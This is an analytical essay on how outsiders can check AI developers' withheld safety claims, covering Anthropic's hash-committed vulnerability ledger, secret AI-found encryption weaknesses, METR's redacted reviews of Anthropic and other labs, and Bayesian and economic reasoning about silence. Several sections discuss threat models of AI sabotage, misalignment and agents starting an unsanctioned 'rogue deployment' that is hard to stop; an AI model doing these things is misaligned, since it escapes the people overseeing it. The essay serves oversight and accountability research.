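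Epoch AI could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. The number of catalogued flaws rose after Glasswing, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, with Anthropic putting more than $100 million into the effort. A company that pays for more searches will find more flaws even if its model has not improved. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget, as Anthropic did for exploits in Firefox. Anthropic did publish one cost figure, a total of under $20,000 for about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which turned up several dozen findings. Without the same figure for an older model, readers can't tell how much of an improvement that was.

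### Proving that a withheld finding existed

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of findings it was withholding, a method called a hash commitment. The first hashes appeared in the April post, and the company has listed them in a public ledger since May 22.

A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. Nobody has a practical way to recover the text from its code, or to find a second text with the same code.

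Suppose Ana notices that the side door of a theatre does not lock. She tells the manager privately. She also writes down "The side door of the Rex does not lock", adds a long random number so that nobody can find the text by guessing, and runs both through a hash function. She pins the output, 7c1f…, to a public noticeboard, where passers-by learn nothing about the door from it. After the manager has fixed the lock, Ana publishes the sentence and the number, and anyone can run them through the same function. If the result is 7c1f…, she must have had exactly that text when she pinned up the code.

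A matching code doesn't prove that the door was ever unlocked, because the code would match even if Ana had invented the whole story. It also doesn't prove that the problem was serious, because the door might have led only to a broom cupboard. And Ana could have pinned up a hundred codes and revealed only her five best discoveries, so readers could learn little about the other 95 from those five.

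According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hashed document gives the project's name, the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it, and how severe Claude and the outside firm thought it was. Anthropic therefore can't quietly lower its original rating after the maintainers disagree with it. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the document so that anyone can check it against the hash.

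Anthropic also says it never removes a hash from the ledger, which makes it harder to hide failures. If it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the hash stays up, marked as withdrawn, but readers see only the hash and a date and never learn what the finding was. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On November 2 it had 7,349 entries, while Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, so outsiders have nothing to check for the other 30,000 or so.

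The dates are weaker evidence than the texts. In May, Anthropic said that the ledger would let it prove when it had committed to a finding. By November, it warned on its dashboard that the "date committed" came from its own records and could be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that the text existed by the time the hash appeared in public. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by September, in bulk, so a hash could have appeared months after its "date committed".

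To prove that an undisclosed flaw is real, a developer must either have a trusted party examine it or use a stronger technical method, such as a secure enclave or a zero-knowledge proof. Anthropic relied on the security firms, and later the maintainers, to examine the flaws.

### What the ledger showed by November

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has tracked the project since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents his count from the November 2 ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the full breakdown.

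| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Garrity called the 217 fixes a staggering failure. He pointed out that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, while the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000.

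On the same date, Anthropic (2026) reported on its dashboard that maintainers had patched 629 flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the two figures and found both accurate. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, and only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The two figures also show different trends. The dashboard total was 421 when Garrity wrote in September, so it rose by 208 while the ledger added 15. In May, according to Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. By November the share was 12%, so fixes were slow but had not stalled.

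Not all of the 4,866 reported findings are confirmed flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, and says that some of these may be false. The public has not seen most of the findings, although VulnCheck describes all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public". For a finding still within its disclosure period, the ledger shows only a hash, a status, some dates and severity ratings.

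Anthropic's best evidence that the findings are real is that the outside firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed, a true positive rate of 94.2%. The firms reviewed about 17% of all candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Garrity doubted the figure because it had risen while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. But Anthropic deliberately counts duplicates as true positives, because a flaw is real even if someone else found it first. It also counts flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rate therefore measures how often the model found a real bug, which is a more generous measure than how often it found a new bug that mattered.

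Maintainers' assessments were less favorable. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of a batch of 34 Anthropic reports. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Curl is only one project, but Garrity found a similar gap across the ledger in September. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

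This is hard to reconcile with the contractors' 89% agreement with the model. One possible explanation is that Anthropic pays the contractors. Another is that maintainers know better which parts of their program an attacker can reach. The two groups also rated different sets of flaws. Whatever the reason, the rating that supported Anthropic's April claim of thousands of serious flaws looks too high.

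Garrity also counted 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of those flaws. He took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But coordinated disclosure is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers use them, so successful disclosure would also produce a low number. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the debate, as KIberblick points out, and Anthropic has one too.

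A low count of fixes reflects the limited time of the people doing the repairs more than the model's ability. Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by hand. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and each report takes them time to read.

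The ledger also leaves out the largest part of Glasswing. Anthropic said in June that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own code. A company such as Microsoft or Cisco can patch its own products without telling anyone which model found the flaw, so outsiders have no hashes or status records to check that number against.

### Weaknesses in encryption

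Coordinated disclosure works best when maintainers can fix a flaw within a few months. In late 2026 AI developers found flaws that will take much longer to deal with. Anthropic had earlier explained the difference between mistakes in encryption code, which a patch can correct, and weaknesses in an algorithm, which force everyone who uses it to move to a different one. The encryption flaws that Mythos Preview first found were coding mistakes, but Anthropic's models later began to find flaws in the mathematics of the algorithms themselves.

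By November, there were rumours that AI companies were hiding such results. On November 28, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to suspect that they were not. A week later, two companies confirmed that they had unpublished findings.

The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported on December 3 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinates closely with it.

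In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

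The statement did not mention a pause. The companies said they would not publish their methods or exact timelines, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that they did not name any affected algorithm. They set no date for publishing the details and released no hashes with the statement, so outsiders have less to check than they do with the Glasswing ledger. Hashes would have let the companies show later what they knew in December.

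The official warnings were hard to reconcile as well. On December 2, the NSA issued its own notice calling the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger lies mainly in the future. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. A bank deciding how urgently to replace its systems would want to know how much computing power that would take, and for which algorithm.

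Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports some of this secrecy. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, particularly when defenders need time to prepare, but she objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many people have openly tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would mean less reason to trust it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

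US intelligence officials, according to VandeHei, fear instead that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause makes more sense if the American companies are far ahead, because continued research would then produce something worth stealing that rivals could not soon develop themselves. If rivals are close behind, a pause mostly delays defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses without the other's help, which suggests that others could too, but the two companies did not say whether they had found the same ones.

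The NSA may go further than a temporary pause. According to a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on such research. Citing the same report, Faisal's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026) adds that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all paused their work, although VandeHei had written that it was unclear whether all of them did. The proposals include requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limiting commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI, and giving the NSA a first look at significant findings.

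Under Goldwasser's distinction, giving the government a first look is a rule about disclosure, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American systems, so it could have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. Limiting what commercial users can investigate would instead slow the research itself, including work by people trying to find out whether their own encryption is safe.

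## Autonomy and AI research tests: reviewers who see more than they may publish

Much of Anthropic's evidence about AI speeding up AI research is information about the company itself, such as the scores of unreleased models, the computing power it uses for training and what its staff say about their work. Unlike the details of a patched software flaw, these facts stay sensitive for as long as rivals could use them. Anthropic therefore shows some of the evidence to outside reviewers, who publish a judgement on it.

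METR has published a series of these reviews since October 2025. It also runs its own tests, and evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September 2026.

The terms of access partly determine how much readers learn. A company with a redaction right can cut passages from a review, and one with a veto can block the whole review. Cuts do less harm if the reviewer is allowed to disclose them and say whether they affected the conclusions. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, Lucas Sato listed what the published version left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions. Readers could not check that claim, but they knew roughly what had been cut.

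### From the 2025 pilot to a survey of 16 employees

In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR followed up on the drafts and received additional private evidence, in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review were revised several times as a result, so the published texts do not show how strong Anthropic's case was at the start. METR found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified its redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. Readers could see where text had been removed but could not check whether the stated reasons applied to it.

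METR handled revisions more openly in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published one review of the February 11 version and another of the March 3 version. It recommended the earlier review, which covered the report as METR first received it. Readers could compare the two to see what had changed.

For the March review, METR had the report with its five redacted passages restored, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which outsiders could check for themselves.

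METR's next review, in May, shows how much a reviewer can learn from an ordinary questionnaire. It covered the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. The models had already reached the maximum score on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

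METR obtained the list of questions and found that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic had already disclosed that five people at first gave a higher answer and that it had followed up with them. METR learned privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It wrote that an accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

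METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but said the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish this. If it had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded partly by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed METR's May review, but did neither. METR was free throughout to say that it was reviewing the report, so Anthropic could not easily have vetoed the review without people noticing. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

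The review had two other limits. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave its internal research tests and monitoring results out of the public report. The review also took about two months, from March 6 to May 8. In April, before readers could see this outside opinion on Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply.

### Four companies in one report

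METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

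Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's unedited reasoning, along with private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

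The report opens by stating that, except where METR says otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is limited because METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details that the report does not mention, so readers cannot judge the relevance of those details for themselves.

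METR had also agreed that any company could withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its private information. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell from the report whether a fifth dropped out after seeing unfavourable results.

METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development, but the study itself says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

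### The October review

On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of the section on misalignment (a model acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it) in Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced much deeper access for METR, but this review began under the old terms.

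Anthropic again had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and again made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved part of its method after comments from the company, but did not change any conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also lowered their opinion of one of Anthropic's safeguards. A review can therefore be published without redactions and still depend on evidence that the company removed from the public report.

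### The November assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's most detailed study of Anthropic was also the one in which redactions mattered most. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent about eleven weeks on the work, finishing on October 29, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for analysing data.

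*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than METR expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It worked from records and interviews, so it could analyse Anthropic's figures more easily than it could verify them.

Coverage of the assessment includes several figures that are easy to confuse:

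| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 times | How fast Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | The judgement of most of the METR team, who would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| 1.9 times | How fast scores on Anthropic's benchmark index have risen since October 2025, compared with before | METR's main calculation (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
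| 1.4 times | The rise in scores when models from all developers are included | An alternative calculation by METR |
| 1.97 times | The acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators | METR's calculation from the private August risk report |
| About 12 times | How much faster employees feel they work with the best internal model | Informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system |

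Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR divided the index's yearly rise since October 2025 by its yearly rise before then. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9. This ratio depends heavily on the earlier period. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase. If the normal earlier pace was 12 points a year, the same 19 points would give a ratio of about 1.6.

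The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

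The 12-fold figure is compatible with the others. An employee who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, or may find that the idea was bad. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. It estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the answer.

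### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR found it hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

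Readers can examine the public part of the argument. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the data now include unreleased models. He writes that with public models alone, someone could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including the internal models makes that much harder to argue, and it raised the estimate to about 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

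Outsiders find it much harder to check how much of the acceleration comes from AI, or whether it will continue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. He infers that the public figures are only the part of the case METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gives less support to his reading.

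Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly commercial and partly about safety. Publishing a method for speeding up AI research would help its competitors, and it could do harm if a faster race is dangerous. This reason is more convincing for redacting a description of a training technique than for redacting a rough estimate of how much time it saved. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence was of each kind.

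AP (2026) simplified the result further, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure, and it is still uncertain how far the gains carry over to open-ended research.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's work also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested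 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubt. This mattered because a sustained doubling due to AI is Anthropic's own warning sign. Someone who read only the public version could think the company was safely below its threshold.

The reason Anthropic later gave for cutting METR's text does not explain this omission well. The phrase "just below 2, and possibly above" gives no information about how to speed up research. Anthropic could have redacted the comparison from METR's November publications but did not, which suggests that it was not especially sensitive. By then, readers had gone without it for about three months.

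METR published a second document on November 5, a review of the August report's section on automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR says the review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

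METR's later estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI counts. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace has tripled, the same share gives about 2.6 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the assessment team, concluded from the report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. People without the redacted evidence have little basis for judging whether it has.

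Public data had allowed only a very rough estimate. In July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. His estimate was also of individual researchers' output, which can double without doubling the company's overall progress, so it did not refute Anthropic's August statement.

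### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Six weeks before the November assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a reviewer's verdict is not enough. She was writing in a personal capacity about the risk of humans losing control of AI. Many people were then talking about outside bodies "verifying" companies' safety claims, which Cotra thought premature because most of the claims were too vague to prove or disprove and there were no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wanted investigators to work more like scientists, testing hypotheses and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible.

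Under this approach, which she calls evidence transparency, readers still have to trust that investigators are not lying, but they should not have to trust them on difficult questions of interpretation. A reader with the evidence can accept METR's figures and still reject its conclusion.

Cotra expects three benefits. First, AI companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to try them. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share such details privately, so they rely mainly on public documents, which she says are rarely specific enough. Second, scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards. A catastrophe would harm these scientists too, but they have much less to gain from faster progress than company employees do, so they might balance safety and speed differently. Third, other experts could judge the evaluators, which would make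 it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra concedes that investigators have limited time and must accept some redactions to protect intellectual property. Her example is METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks careful readers could interpret that evidence about as well as she could.

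Readers of the November assessment were in a worse position because they could examine the index calculation but not most of the evidence that METR found more informative. They therefore could not properly judge METR's interpretation of that evidence.

The redactions in the assessment also conflict with the first of Cotra's benefits. She wants competitors to learn from published evidence, and Anthropic redacted material to prevent that. Companies could serve both aims by publishing how they keep AI safe and withholding how they build it faster. But this separation is hardest when the question is whether AI is speeding up research, because the evidence is largely about how a company builds its models.

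### The dispute over METR's independence

The more evidence a company withholds, the more readers have to rely on the reviewer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away. He quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He wrote that rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, since an auditor who had lived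 with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Anthropic announced its terms in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Evaluators would see the material the company withholds to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets, and would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic wanted them to understand its systems as well as it does.

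Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools and systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis but can require some redactions, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

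METR set out its own approach in the same month. Under the terms it applied in November, it may say whether a company such as Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

These terms partly address the objection about independence. Anthropic has no veto, so it can't suppress an unwelcome conclusion, and METR published one when it found that the company had plausibly crossed its warning threshold. The terms don't address social ties. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work but needs the company's cooperation to do it. METR also receives free model use from several AI companies. In May, METR admitted that working relationships had affected its decisions, which is better evidence of a problem than its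 shared office.

Gyges's objection still has force on staffing. Two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks do about half a year's work for one person, and the November assessment covered only one company and one main question. Six embedded employees can do more, but they would have to follow training, safeguards and incidents at a company that releases new models every few months.

The objection about authority still applies under these terms, because METR has access by agreement with the company it is reviewing, whereas a bank supervisor has access by law. METR can tell the public about redactions, and Anthropic would damage its reputation if it ended the arrangement after a critical report. But METR can't require Anthropic to hand over a document, delay a model or restore a redacted passage. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should get the full report and supported a proposal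 to subpoena Anthropic.

A second reviewer could check METR's interpretation without Anthropic having to publish its secrets. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Readers would have more reason to believe METR's estimate if another team saw the same private evidence and independently reached a similar one. Adding reviewers who each study a different subject would not provide this check.

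## How withheld evidence changes what a claim can prove

Readers of METR's November assessment had to decide how far to trust a conclusion after Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence for it. Readers of any redacted safety claim have the same problem, but they can trust the claim partially rather than fully accept or dismiss it. They can use probability theory to calculate how much a missing detail matters, and economists have studied what to infer when someone chooses not to disclose one.

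### How far a test result should move a reader

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, and it is simplest when written with odds. A 20% chance that a model is dangerous is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | dangerous) / P(result | safe).

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how often a dangerous model would produce this result with how often a safe model would.

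In a hypothetical case, a reader initially thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The developer's test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and it does not flag this model. A dangerous model would pass 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1/9. The odds that the model is dangerous fall from 0.25 to about 0.028, a probability of about 3%.

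Now suppose the developer says nothing about elicitation, and the reader thinks it 50% likely that weak elicitation cut the detection rate to 30%. The reader's expected detection rate is then 60%, so a dangerous model would pass 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.9, and a pass lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only to 10%.

If the test raises an alarm instead, and the reader knows the methods, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 69%. If the developer withholds the methods, the reader may think there is a 50% chance that it set a loose threshold, one that wrongly flags half of safe models. The average false-alarm rate is then 30%, the ratio drops to 3, and the chance that the model is dangerous rises only to 43%.

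| What the reader believes about the test | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Known methods: catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 3% | 69% |
| 50% likely that it catches only 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 50% likely that it wrongly flags 50% | 3% | 43% |

When an evaluation finds no dangerous capability, the most damaging doubt is whether the developer tried hard enough to elicit one. A developer that wants people to believe its model is safe therefore needs to show how hard it tried. A warning is most vulnerable to doubt about the threshold, so the developer needs to show that a harmless model would probably not have triggered it too.

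Disclosure can also make a result less convincing. If the developer in the example revealed that its elicitation had been weak, the reader's estimate of the chance of danger after a clean result would be 16%, not much below the initial 20%. Such a developer benefits from saying nothing, because the reader's estimate then stays at 10%.

People who start from different beliefs can still disagree after seeing the same warning. Someone who began with a 2% belief that the danger was real would move to about 16% if the methods were known, but only to about 6% if the methods were hidden and they doubted the threshold. A warning with hidden methods therefore does little to persuade a sceptic.

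Nobody can measure these detection rates directly, because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous to try a test on. Readers have to estimate the rates from details such as the number of attempts, the tools and the human baseline. The worry about elicitation is realistic, since other researchers got far higher scores than Meta had on a set of Meta's own hacking tests.

### What to infer from silence

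So far, the reader has treated the missing detail as a matter of chance. But the developer knew the detail and left it out, and the reader can learn something from that omission.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the basic argument in 1981. In one model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Suppose every used car has a certificate with an inspection score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally common, and any seller can show the certificate. If no one showed it, buyers would pay the price of an average car, which scores 50. Sellers with scores above 50 would then do better to show their certificates. Buyers would realise that the remaining cars score 25 on average, so sellers with scores above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only sellers of the worst cars withhold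 their certificates, a process economists call unravelling.

Unravelling requires that buyers know the seller has a score, that showing it costs nothing, and that buyers can check it. In 1985 Ronald Dye examined what happens when the first condition fails. Suppose one seller in four never had the car inspected, and buyers can't tell which. Sellers with low scores can then pass as uninspected. Those with scores above 33 still show their certificates, but those below 33 do better by keeping quiet. Half of all sellers now show no certificate. Half of their cars were never inspected and would score 50 on average, and the other half average about 17. Buyers therefore value a car with no certificate at about 33, instead of almost nothing.

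*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* applies the same idea to companies whose investors can't tell whether managers know nothing or are withholding bad news, and it also finds that disclosure is partial. It adds that if investors learn of bad news from another source, and the managers then produce information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, the managers evidently had that information before.

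When a dangerous-capability evaluation leaves out evidence for an innocent reason, the reason is usually that publishing it would be hazardous, not that the evaluator lacks it. The theory still applies, with two qualifications. The first is that the hazard must plausibly explain why that particular item was withheld. It could explain missing questions about weapons, but not a missing human baseline that anyone can look up, so readers may treat a gap like the missing baseline much more like a hidden inspection score.

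The second is that Dye's innocent sellers have cars of average quality, because whether a seller had an inspection is unrelated to the quality of the car. In biology, how hazardous evidence is to publish can depend on what it shows. A set of questions about weapons is sensitive whatever the model scores on it, but a transcript of the model's answers is dangerous mainly if the answers are good. Withholding transcripts as too hazardous to publish is therefore mild evidence that the model is capable, even if the developer's reason is honest.

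Whether evidence is bad news for a speaker also depends on what the speaker wants people to believe. Silence from a company that wants to sell a model suggests that the model is more dangerous than the company says, while silence from a group that wants a law against dangerous models suggests that its evidence of danger is weak. Anthropic was both selling models and warning about them in 2023, so readers could draw opposite conclusions from the same missing data.

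### The dispute over evidence of biological risk

In 2023 an anonymous blogger known as 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn proposed that a case for restricting such models must show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lack of that information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If equipment, materials or practical skill account for nearly all the difficulty, a model that supplies only knowledge adds little danger.

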